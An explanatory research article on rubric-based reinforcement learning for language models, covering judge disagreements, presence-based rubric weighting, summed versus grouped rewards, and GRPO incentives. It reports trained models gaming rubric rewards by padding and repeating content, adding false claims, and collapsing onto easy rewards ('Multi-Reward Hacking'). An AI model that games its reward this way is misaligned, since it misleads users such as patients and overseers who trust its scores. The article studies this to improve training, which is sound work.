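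The judges in this study consider, in this order, whether an answer addresses the question, suits the person asking, is accurate and avoids unnecessary length. They then give one overall preference instead of separate ratings. An answer wins only if the judge chooses it in both presentation orders. The percentages exclude all other pairs, which are mostly ties. The table lists the counts for starting model preferred, undecided and trained model preferred, in that order. The percentages are averages over the three training runs, so they can differ slightly from percentages calculated from the pooled counts.

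| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: counts | Decided pairs won by starting model | GPT-5.6-luna: counts | Decided pairs won by starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 136 / 93 / 71 | 65.7% | 229 / 55 / 16 | 93.6% |
| Science | 3 / 35 / 262 | 1.2% | 151 / 134 / 15 | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 45 / 117 / 138 | 24.3% | 81 / 114 / 99 | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0 / 8 / 292 | 0.0% | 4 / 30 / 266 | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges prefer the starting model, as in the Scale AI study. GPT-5.6-luna's preference is strong, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is much weaker. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the starting model in fewer than half of all 300 pairs, and its percentage varied between the three runs by about 13 points either side of the average.

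In writing, by contrast, both judges almost always prefer the trained model, and in dialogue both lean towards it. Rubric-based training can therefore produce answers that judges prefer even when they don't see the rubric, and these judges don't generally prefer untrained models.

### Why the judges disagree about science

In science, the two judges had almost opposite preferences. The 90.3 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna somewhat overstates the contrast because it excludes the 134 of 300 pairs on which that judge was undecided. Across all pairs, it preferred the starting model in half and the trained model in 5 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 87 per cent.

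To trace the source of the split, the ByteDance researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro mark the same answers against four general criteria, one at a time. One criterion requires an answer to include only helpful material and avoid repetition. Even when DeepSeek-V4-Pro had preferred the trained model's answer, that answer met this criterion at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with 35 to 42 per cent for the starting model's answer to the same question.

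The questions come from ResearchQA, and training raised the score on that benchmark's own rubrics from 51.8 to 62.9. The trained model's answers covered more ground but suited the asker less well, and they addressed the main request about as often as before. The researchers conclude that the extra coverage outweighs the extra length in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments but not in GPT-5.6-luna's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's separate marks support its half of this explanation. The study reports no such marks from GPT-5.6-luna for these answers, so the other half is inferred from its verdicts.

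Both judges may be right. Someone starting a literature review might want every method listed and skim past the repetition, while someone with a narrow question would prefer the shorter answer. Giving up brevity for coverage is harder to defend in medicine, where the reader may be a frightened parent looking for one instruction.

Judge models often differ widely when the right verdict is unclear. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested judges on classifying answers and found that two set-ups differing only in the model disagreed on 36.5 per cent of ambiguous items. Such disagreement makes the Scale AI result for science less secure than the one for medicine. The 37.6 per cent win rate appears to come from GPT-5.4 alone. If so, a judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's priorities might have put the trained model ahead.

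The judges were also split over other models, which the ByteDance researchers trained with the criteria regrouped so that several must be met together. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model to these in 33.1 per cent of decided medical pairs and 1.6 per cent of decided science pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80.2 and 59.7 per cent. Both judges thus rated the regrouped training above standard training in medicine, but they disagreed on whether it improved on the starting model.

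### Whether the judge prompt disfavours long answers

A judge that isn't given the rubric still follows instructions. In the Scale AI study, those instructions amount to a short general rubric, several parts of which count against long answers.

On the factual correctness scale, an answer with no detectable errors gets 7, one or two minor errors give 5, three or four give 3, and five or more give 1. Suppose one answer to the parent of the feverish child makes ten claims, one of them false, and another makes thirty, three of them false. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but the first should get a 5 and the second a 3. A model could therefore lose two points just by writing more at the same accuracy.

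The measured loss of 0.85 is smaller than that. If the judges applied the scale literally, the average rating fell from the equivalent of between one and two errors per answer to between two and three, while the answers became 2.8 times as long. On that reading, errors increased more slowly than length. The trained model's answers contain more mistakes, as the researchers' separate count of claims also found, but the ratings don't show that each statement became less reliable. For a patient who may act on any of the statements, the number of errors is arguably a better measure than the share of statements that are wrong.

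The prompt also tells judges to pay special attention to correctness, to count specific false claims, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Taken literally, this last rule seldom applies, because the starting model's average of 4.85 means that its answers usually contain errors too. But the rule still tells judges to be suspicious of long lists with several errors, which closely resemble what the trained model writes.

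Padding can lower an answer's score on two of the five dimensions. Conciseness measures only padding, and on the relevance scale an answer that is mostly on topic "with some drift or padding" gets a 4. The plain average of the five dimensions falls by 0.79 after training. Without conciseness it falls by 0.26, and without relevance as well it rises by 0.02, because the gain in completeness then offsets the losses in correctness and safety. On HealthBench, the average falls by 0.24 with all five dimensions and rises by 0.05 without conciseness. On these ratings, a reader who didn't mind padding would have little reason to prefer the starting model.

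Most readers do mind length, however, and judges that aren't warned against it tend to err towards longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human annotators considered two answers equally good and the judge model didn't, the judge chose the longer one 68.7 per cent of the time. Warning the judge against length may partly correct this bias, but no one has established whether the Scale AI prompt corrects it by the right amount or by too much.

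The tendency differs between model families. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026; not the similarly titled paper by Liu and colleagues) compared answers with padded versions of the same answers. Gemini and Llama judges preferred the padded versions, Claude slightly preferred the originals, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. In the Scale AI comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most favourable to the trained model and Gemini 3 Pro the least, the opposite of what we would expect if these preferences had decided the result. However, the two studies may have tested different versions of the models.

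The amount of detail in the judge's prompt may matter too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, judges were lenient 81.3 per cent of the time with the basic prompt and 52.4 per cent with the longest one. The Scale AI prompt is detailed. It applies equally to both answers, but a strict judge will find more to criticise in the longer answer.

Two results from other prompts and models help show how far the Scale AI finding depends on the wording of its prompt. Both judges still preferred the starting model in medicine with the ByteDance prompt, which lists length last among four considerations, but this isn't a neutral comparison because the prompt still mentions length. *Eat Your Precision* used the Scale AI prompt unchanged on a model trained with a different reward that also penalizes unnecessary and false sentences. That model beat its starting model in 68.0 per cent of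 comparisons on RubricHub's medical questions and 74.1 per cent on HealthBench, so the prompt doesn't always lead judges to prefer the starting model. But its answers were also 2.6 times shorter than those of the model trained in the standard way, so the result doesn't show how judges using the prompt would rate an answer that is long for good reason.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. In early experiments the model's plans became much longer, so the researchers let it reason at any length but penalized it if the final plan exceeded a strict limit. Machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training, and preferred the trained model's for 70 per cent of research goals.

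The grader in that study was a frozen copy of the starting model. In the Scale AI test of candidate graders, a model of the same name was by far the most lenient, which could have led to poor results here. The length limit may have prevented them, but another difference was that the grader also checked the relevant part of each plan against seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and being efficient in cost and effort. It counted a criterion as met only if the plan broke none of them. The experts also reviewed the rubrics and approved 84 per cent of them, so their preferences may not have been fully independent of the rubrics' criteria.

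## What rubrics reward and what they leave out

Judges working without the rubric rated the trained model higher only for completeness, which is also what most rubric points reward. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 rubric criteria for 500 questions by what each requires the grader to check. Presence-based criteria require an answer to include something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, while absence-based criteria require it to avoid something, such as a false statement or an invented detail.

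Presence-based criteria carry 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6 per cent. The remaining 1.1 per cent fits neither class. The table lists the categories, a paraphrased example of each from RubricHub, and the corresponding weights in HealthBench.

| Category | Example | Weight in RubricHub (%) | Weight in HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | Discusses treatment options for the condition | 3.3 | 4.7 |
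| List of items | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| Specific statement | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4 | 31.6 |
| Safety disclaimer | Advises seeing a healthcare provider before acting | 8.4 | 18.6 |
| Style | Uses language that a layperson can understand | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| All presence-based | | 90.2 | 76.1 |
| Verified correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6 | 7.8 |
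| Constraint | Does not invent eligibility criteria | 5.0 | 14.7 |
| All absence-based | | 8.6 | 22.5 |

Only the criteria for verified correctness, with 3.6 per cent of the weight, require the grader to check independently whether an answer's claims are true. Criteria for specific statements carry nearly half the weight and also reward correctness if the rubric itself is correct, but they cover only the statements they list. If an answer to the parent of the feverish child names two correct causes and then gives the wrong dose of paracetamol, it earns the points for the causes and loses none for the dose unless another criterion covers it.

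HealthBench is more balanced partly because its physicians also wrote criteria with negative points. For this comparison, the researchers counted each of these as an absence-based criterion, which an answer meets by avoiding the fault.

The boundary between the two classes is blurry. For example, plain language counts as presence-based, although it largely means avoiding jargon. Moving every style criterion to the other class would change the RubricHub split to 78.9 and 19.9 per cent, and the HealthBench split to 67.5 and 31.1. The sorting model also seems to have made mistakes, such as labelling a HealthBench criterion about how the features of two skin conditions overlap as a list of items. Such mistakes make the individual categories less reliable, but are unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

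### Why faults are harder to list

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a rubric writer can list desirable content in advance but not all the ways an answer can go wrong. For example, a physician can quickly write down what to tell the parent of a sick child: seek care now, these are the likely causes, keep the child drinking. But the answer might also give a wrong dose, invent a statistic, offer false reassurance, spend a page on vaccination schedules or go wrong in ways the physician did not foresee.

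An answer might also put the right advice in the wrong place. In one answer printed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, which is more than the average length of a starting model's whole answer in the Scale AI study. The answer still meets any criterion that only requires the instruction.

The way RubricHub was built probably adds to the imbalance. Some of its criteria come from a reference answer, which shows what to include but contains few of the mistakes a weaker model will make. Others come from comparing two strong answers, which probably differ more in what they cover than in serious errors. Gunjal and colleagues had recommended pitfall criteria for frequent or high-risk errors, but following that advice requires knowing which errors are frequent.

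One general criterion, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", can in principle cover every false claim, but it yields only a single pass-or-fail mark. An answer with one false claim gets the same mark as an answer with ten, so errors after the first don't lower the mark further. If all sixteen answers in a GRPO group contain an error, they all fail, and the criterion doesn't change their rewards relative to each other.

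Researchers who study rubric quality also tend to treat such general criteria as a defect. *C2* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics. Its researchers examined 80 rubrics written by the untrained version, without knowing which version had written them. They labelled 33.8 per cent ambiguous because the rubrics relied only on abstract questions, such as whether the answer is accurate. They used another error label for rubrics that omit an important requirement of the question.

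*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that rubrics miss important differences. The group, at Meta, tested whether a rubric helps a judge choose the better of two answers. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy as the judge on 350 difficult pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark and on a larger collection of human preferences. GPT-4o also wrote the rubrics.

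| Rubric | JudgeBench (%) | Human preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written after seeing eight sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Refined by the method of Shen and colleagues | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Rubrics written from the question alone made the judge worse on both sets. Rubrics worked much better when their writer saw real answers first, which fits the view that a writer can't foresee what will separate good answers from bad ones. On human preferences, however, even these rubrics did slightly worse than no rubric.

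Shen and colleagues propose a different fix from the one the Scale AI analysis suggests. They split any criterion that more than two of the eight sample answers meet into finer ones, and discard criteria that favour a weaker model's answers. The average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The resulting rubrics describe a good answer more precisely, but they do not directly address padding or unlisted errors. When Qwen3-4B was trained on these rubrics, its score on the hardest part of HealthBench rose by 12.5 points for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy. Shen and colleagues also point out that a negative criterion can always be reworded as a positive one. This works arithmetically, but someone still has to think of the fault first.

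Several groups therefore study actual answers when they write criteria. In *Rubricon*, a model writes some deliberately weak answers that the current rubric may fail to penalize, and others meant to satisfy every criterion. A reviewing model that doesn't see the rubric lists the defects and omissions in these answers, and any that the rubric doesn't cover become new criteria. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), human experts read several model answers and restate what the user wants before they write any criteria.

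*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of 31 prompts on Saudi dialect and culture, uses the same positive criteria for every model but bases the negative criteria on each model's own errors. This is practical for a one-off test, but in training the answers change as the model learns, so a list of faults drawn from early answers can go out of date.

Other rubric collections show that writers can include more negative criteria. In *PRBench* (2025), experts give criteria weights from −10 to 10, and one example deducts points for discussing an irrelevant section of US tax law. *ARES* (2026), an automated pipeline, requires both positive and negative criteria at every level of difficulty. *ConRub-Med* (2026) covers 5,166 questions, about 90 per cent of them from medical collections. Each question has the same two general control criteria, plus an average of 9.5 specific criteria on which three models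 agreed. RubricHub's 8.6 per cent is therefore partly a design choice, though writers can list only the faults that someone has foreseen or observed.

### How training changed the answers

For the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues compared how fully the starting and final models satisfied the criteria in each category, as judged by the reference panel. Criteria are weighted by points, and a criterion that only some of the panel judges satisfied gets partial credit. The last column shows the change on HealthBench, which was not used in training.

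| Category | Starting model (%) | Trained model (%) | Change (points) | Change on HealthBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | 35.0 | 58.4 | +23.4 | +8.6 |
| List of items | 28.0 | 46.1 | +18.1 | +10.7 |
| Specific statement | 21.1 | 33.7 | +12.5 | +8.6 |
| Safety disclaimer | 25.6 | 60.4 | +34.9 | +10.8 |
| Style | 54.2 | 59.9 | +5.7 | +1.2 |
| All presence-based | 27.6 | 42.5 | +14.9 | +8.7 |
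| Verified correctness | 36.2 | 39.1 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Constraint | 59.4 | 53.0 | −6.3 | −4.5 |
| All absence-based | 51.6 | 49.6 | −2.0 | −0.3 |

Safety disclaimers improved most. They carry only 8.4 per cent of the weight but supplied over a fifth of the total gain, calculated by multiplying each category's change by its weight. Among the factual criteria, the less specific ones improved more. Satisfaction rose by 23 points for mentioning a topic, 18 for listing items and 12.5 for making a particular statement.

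The same calculation shows how little the rubric discourages faults. The trained model violated constraints more often, which lowered its score by about 0.3 points out of 100, while presence-based criteria raised it by nearly 14.

The small decline in how often answers met absence-based criteria comes entirely from constraints. Answers met the criteria for verified correctness slightly more often on both sets of questions, so the decline is not evidence that they became less correct by the rubric's own standards.

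The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or from roughly 350 to 950 words. On HealthBench, it grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

*Eat Your Precision* reports the same pattern in its own medical run, this time graded by GPT-5.4. Presence-based satisfaction rose from 20.3 to 35.3 per cent, absence-based satisfaction fell from 40.4 to 37.2 per cent, and average length rose from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. After standard training, the model won only 3.1 per cent of comparisons against its starting model on RubricHub and 7.1 per cent on HealthBench. According to the results table, the higher win rates quoted earlier from the paper's abstract, 10.6 and 22.1 per cent, are for a variant that adds criteria during training.

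GPT-5.4 also judged whether each sentence was both necessary and factually correct. The share that passed fell from 46.6 to 25.5 per cent. If sentences stayed about the same length, the text that passed roughly doubled, from about 1,100 to 2,300 characters, while the rest grew fivefold, from about 1,300 to 6,900. A reader might pass more sentences, because GPT-5.4 judged necessity against the rubric and could count a helpful sentence as unnecessary if the rubric omitted its topic.

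A printed answer to a question about coughs and allergies is an example of the extra text. The model trained in the standard way answers the question, signs off with "Stay well!" and its own name, and then starts again. It recommends the allergy drug cetirizine in four places. The restarts also add items missing from the first version, including air filters, another prescription drug and a list of emergency symptoms of a severe allergic reaction. Under a presence-based rubric, each addition is another chance to meet a criterion, and the repetition loses no points.

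In a second example, the model correctly calculates the work done by a force field around a circle as 2π, then adds a verification step claiming that the field is conservative, which would make the work zero. It dismisses the contradiction and repeats 2π. A criterion that requires the correct value would give full credit despite the false claim.

### What "less factual" means

An answer can become less factual because it contains more false claims or because a larger share of its claims are false. Mahmoud and colleagues examined both by counting the total claims and false claims in answers to 200 questions at eight checkpoints. They then looked at how these counts varied with rubric satisfaction for the same question.

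Comparing answers to different questions would be misleading, because difficult questions tend to have both lower rubric scores and more errors. Suppose that, over training, the rubric score on an easy question rises from 60 to 70 per cent and the number of false claims rises from 1 to 2. On a hard question, the score rises from 20 to 30 per cent and false claims from 5 to 6. On each question, false claims increase as the score rises. But if we pool the four answers, the correlation between score and false claims is −0.88, which wrongly suggests that satisfying the rubric makes answers more accurate. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

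The researchers avoid it by subtracting each question's own average from every measurement:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t}=x_{i,t}-\bar{x}_i$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is a measurement for question $i$ at checkpoint $t$, such as the number of false claims, and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over all checkpoints. In the example, both questions then move from 5 points below their average satisfaction to 5 above, and from half a false claim below their average to half above, so the correlation becomes +1.

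The table shows the correlations the researchers found with this method. The length column uses all 500 questions. The error rate is the share of incorrect claims.

| Criteria satisfied | Answer length | Total claims | Incorrect claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All presence-based | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Safety disclaimer | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| All absence-based | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
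| Verified correctness | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Constraint | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.13 |

Among answers to a question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but not a higher share of false claims. On this evidence, "less factual" means more false claims per answer, with each claim about as reliable as before. The correlation with false claims is weak, at 0.20, and accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation. On HealthBench the correlations are weaker still, at 0.17 for total claims, 0.07 for incorrect claims and −0.01 for the error rate. The researchers note that the error rate on HealthBench generally held steady or rose during training, so treating it as constant is an approximation.

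Whether an answer meets the criteria for verified correctness is barely related to how many false claims it makes. Answers that meet these criteria tend to make slightly more claims, possibly because a grader can credit a correct explanation only if the answer contains one. Meeting the constraints is more closely related to accuracy, but the relationship is still weak.

If an answer grows from 20 claims to 50 and the share of false claims stays at 10 per cent, the number of false claims rises from 2 to 5.

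Patients may follow several pieces of advice at once, however, and they usually can't tell which are wrong. If each false claim had a one in ten chance of leading to harm, the chance of at least one harmful error would rise from 19 per cent with two false claims to 41 per cent with five. A doctor checking the answer would also have to verify 50 claims instead of 20.

The longer answer also contains 45 true claims instead of 18, and one of the additional 27 might describe a warning sign that prompts someone to go to hospital. Whether the extra true claims justify the extra false ones depends on what the short answer already covered. If it told the parent to seek care immediately, 27 more true claims about fever add little, while a false one about dosage could still do harm.

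### Whether the imbalance causes the decline

Mahmoud and colleagues state that their evidence is correlational. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty but not for training time. Satisfaction, length and the number of claims all rose during training, so they would correlate even if something other than the rubric's emphasis on presence had made the answers longer. Longer answers would then meet more presence-based criteria as a by-product.

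The HealthBench results are also inconclusive. The researchers describe the smaller effects there as consistent with its more balanced rubrics, but the model never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't have influenced how it wrote. A more likely reason its answers grew less is that HealthBench contains different kinds of questions.

*Eat Your Precision* includes two further training runs that directly test the effect of changing the balance of rubric criteria. In one, a language model raised the weights of the absence-based criteria. In the other, every rubric gained two general criteria, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct.

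| Training rubric | Average length (characters) | Sentences both necessary and correct (%) | Win rate against starting model, RubricHub (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9,195 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| Absence-based criteria reweighted | 9,106 | 24.2 | 8.5 |
| Two general criteria added | 8,457 | 27.6 | 4.3 |

Neither reweighting nor adding two general criteria helped much. Adding the criteria lowered absence-based satisfaction to 34.0 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent under standard training. This could mean that the imbalance matters less than Mahmoud and colleagues suspect, or that the changes were too weak to correct it. Reweighting increases the penalty only for faults that the rubric already lists. The two general criteria are all-or-nothing and sit among about thirty others, so a long answer that has already failed them can keep gaining points on the others. The same researchers got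 much shorter answers with a reward that checks whether each sentence is necessary and correct, which suggests that the earlier changes were too weak.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes that missing criteria are the main problem in medicine. The researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the criteria combine into a reward, which recovered part of the lost quality.

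## Why a sum of points favours easy criteria: theory and tests on edited answers

In a weighted sum, the points for a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* bases its argument on this. Recognising that a feverish, drowsy child needs urgent care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, whereas almost any model can write a reminder to drink fluids. If the two criteria have equal weight, the reminder earns as many points and is easier to learn. Because the points are added together, a model that misses the need for urgent care can also make up the loss with a few reminders.

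The ByteDance researchers contrast this with clinical protocols. Within one phase of a protocol, such as judging how urgent a case is, the clinician must meet every requirement, and doing well on one doesn't make up for failing another. The researchers therefore group related criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also objects that gains in a sum are "mutually compensatory", and sets the content reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion.

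### What one criterion is worth

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion $i$, and let all weights be positive. The expected reward under a sum, and the extra reward for a small increase in $p_i$, are

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{sum}}]=\frac{\sum_j w_j p_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{sum}}]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The second expression contains only weights, so the difficulty of the criterion makes no difference. Now suppose that the criteria form one group, which counts only if all of them hold, and that the model meets them independently of one another. Then

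$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{group}}]=\prod_j p_j,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{group}}]}{\partial p_i}=\prod_{j\neq i} p_j$$

If a rubric has several groups, the last expression is multiplied by the group's share of the total weight. The table shows the calculation for three equally weighted criteria in the example of the feverish child.

| Criterion | Probability of meeting it | Marginal reward, sum | Marginal reward, group |
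|---|---|---|---|
| Hydration advice | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Two possible causes | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Urgent referral | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

Under the sum, effort is best used on whichever criterion is easiest to improve. Under the group rule, hydration advice would be the better choice only if it were more than 4.5 times as easy to improve as the referral. Hydration advice has little room left to improve in this example, but a RubricHub medical rubric has about thirty criteria, and many of them reward things the model could easily mention but doesn't yet.

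Adding logarithms has a similar effect to multiplying probabilities. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to combine ordinary reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, transforming each reward so that the sum reflects the probability that an answer is good in every respect. For the three criteria above, a sum of log-probabilities gives marginal rewards of 1.1, 1.25 and 5, in the same proportions as those under the group rule.

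The result for the sum holds even if the criteria are not independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The result for the group requires independence, which is unlikely in real answers. For example, a model that recognises an emergency is probably also better at naming its causes, and a page of extra advice may make a clear referral less likely.

### From an incentive to what training does

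The ByteDance researchers say their argument is about the objective and does not prove what the optimiser does. It needs some qualification for GRPO, which learns only from differences between answers to the same question. *CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, splits the GRPO update into one term per criterion. With equal weights, every term has the same coefficient, but a term is zero if all the answers in the batch meet the criterion or all of them miss it. If the model makes the urgent referral with probability 0.2, all eight answers miss it in 17 per cent of batches. At a probability of 0.02, this rises to 85 per cent, and the model learns nothing about the referral from those batches while it continues to learn about easier items.

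Grouping doesn't solve this problem. An answer meets all three criteria in the group above with probability 0.144, so in 29 per cent of batches of eight no answer earns the group's points. The group rule gives no points to answers that meet only the easy criteria, but it can't teach a decision that the model never gets right. *CompoWorld* keeps the sum but gives more weight to criteria that more answers miss. Its reweighted run started behind the ordinary one, but near step 110 it scored about 0.75 on the evaluation set, against about 0.70 for the ordinary run.

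In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for a much simpler case with two rewards, one easy and one hard. The model can follow a strategy that always earns the easy reward, one that mostly aims for the hard reward, or one that earns neither. In their illustration, the first strategy also earns the hard reward 10 per cent of the time, while the second earns the hard reward 91 per cent of the time and the easy one 10 per cent. With equal weights, the two strategies' average rewards are 0.55 and 0.505. The average GRPO update eventually moves all the probability to the easy strategy, even if the model starts out choosing the hard strategy nine times as often as the easy one.

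Their experiments are in mathematics and programming. When they rewarded Qwen3-4B equally for correct answers and for answers under 200 tokens, its answers shrank to 9 tokens. It solved 22.0 per cent of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 63.4 per cent when they rewarded correctness alone. The same mechanism lengthens medical answers, but it shortened these because brevity was the easy criterion. Rewarding only answers that met both conditions did no better, at 21.9 per cent, presumably because a bare guess is sometimes right and then meets both. Giving the easy reward less weight often only delayed the collapse.

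The proof doesn't carry over directly to medical rubrics. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, pursuing one reward largely means giving up the other, but an answer to the parent can include both the hydration advice and the referral. Easy criteria do harm in medical rubrics less directly, by filling the answer with advice that makes the referral hard to notice or by accounting for most of the score differences between answers from which GRPO learns.

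### How grading errors change the value of a criterion

Equal weights produce equal incentives only if the grader distinguishes met from unmet equally well for every criterion. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that a criterion's effective value is its weight times the gap between the grader's average mark for answers that meet it and its average mark for answers that don't. Suppose a grader scoring a 5-point referral criterion credits every real referral but also accepts "see a doctor if this does not improve" 60 per cent of the time. Replacing the vague sentence with a real referral then gains only 2 points on average. With Mistral-7B as a yes-or-no grader, the gap averaged 0.71 across criteria, with a standard deviation of about 0.37.

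A lenient grader can therefore make a hard criterion even less worthwhile. But unequal gaps aren't always harmful. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to equalise the gaps for continuous scores, the share of answer sets ranked fully correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset, partly because the adjustment also magnified noise.

Grading errors are a bigger problem for rules that require several criteria together than for plain sums. If a grader marks each criterion correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently, a perfect answer meets all ten criteria in a group only 60 per cent of the time. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) give evidence of this weakness in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. They address a fault of plain sums, which can credit a criterion even when something it depends on is missing. For instance, an answer can earn points for explaining why a first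 bicarbonate dose should be small even though it gives the wrong dose. Cancelling such credit outright gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 54.6 on 500 HealthBench questions, below the 56.7 for a plain sum. Reducing the credit in proportion to the doubt about whether the prerequisite was met gave 62.9.

### Editing answers before any training

If the sum rewards easy additions, the effect should be visible before training starts. The ByteDance researchers took the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to mimic what trained models do, and recorded how the reward changed. The table shows the changes, in points out of 100, for four ways of combining the criteria. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, rewrites each group of criteria as a short description ending in a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit.

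| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric | One overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

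The paraphrases keep the meaning, so a change of about one point is the background level. Naming an item raises the summed score by far more, 7.3 points. With about thirty criteria, each is worth a little over 3 points on average, so this gain is roughly equal to meeting two more. If the effects add, an answer that drops its key advice and names an extra item would score about 6 points higher, though the researchers didn't test the combination.

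Naming an item is the edit that best supports the argument about sums, because grouping the same criteria without rewording them removes the gain. The other edits support it less. Deleting the key advice barely lowers the score under the grouped criteria either. Many groups have probably already failed because of another criterion, so a further omission can't lower their score. The sum alone also doesn't explain why the deletion loses less than a third of the points for an average criterion. The starting model may often have missed the relevant criterion already, or the grader may have given credit for what remained.

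The rubric is missing a criterion that forbids the needless test. ProRubric's failure clauses penalize the test, but so does a grader that reads the unchanged rubric and gives one overall rating. Such a grader can apply its own judgement to faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

### The same edits in other domains

The researchers repeated the naming edit on 300 training questions in each of their other domains. They also tried adding correct, relevant material that nobody had requested. The last column shows how standard training changed the model's average score on four general criteria: answering the main request first, suiting the person asking, avoiding repetition, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones.

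| Domain | Name an item | Add unrequested substance | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |

In science, just naming an item doesn't detectably raise the reward, and 195 of the 300 edits left it unchanged. The science criteria often ask for a derivation, such as working out the minimum energy for a reaction, which a model can't provide by mentioning a term. But adding real content does raise the reward, so the reward still encourages longer answers even where empty mentions fail.

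Medicine has the largest gains from both edits and the largest decline after training, as the argument predicts. The other domains don't fit the prediction. Science has the smallest gains from the edits but declines more than dialogue, while writing has a large gain from added substance but improves after training. The ByteDance researchers don't explain why writing improves, though they suggest that writing models may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

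The gains for unrequested substance are also hard to attribute to the sum alone. The researchers describe this substance as material that no criterion asked for, but a sum adds points only when the grader marks a criterion as met. Either some of the material did meet criteria, or the grader was generous to fuller answers. There is some evidence of generosity. Doubao-lite, from the same model family as the training grader, credited 27.5 per cent of physician criteria against DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgement in the starting model's answers, and 44 to 46 per cent after training.

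Another test varied where the extra material went. On 35 medical answers with additions of similar length, the sum rose by about the same amount whether the material came at the end (41.4 points) or inside the answer (40.3). ProRubric's reward rose more, by 48.8 and 52.1 points respectively. The sample is small and the additions roughly doubled the answers' length, but grouping doesn't remove the incentive to add material.

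### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a different theory in *Chasing the Tail* (ICLR 2026). They argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from a reward's failure to tell excellent answers from very good ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had measured how true quality peaks as training moves a model away from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues ask which of the reward's errors matter most as this happens.

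Take all the answers the starting model might give to a question, and rank them by true quality from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The reward ranks the same answers, perhaps in a different order. Let $f^{-1}(u)$ be the true rank of the answer that the reward places at $u$, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal result of training then has an average true rank of

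$$\int_0^1 \omega(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad \omega(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

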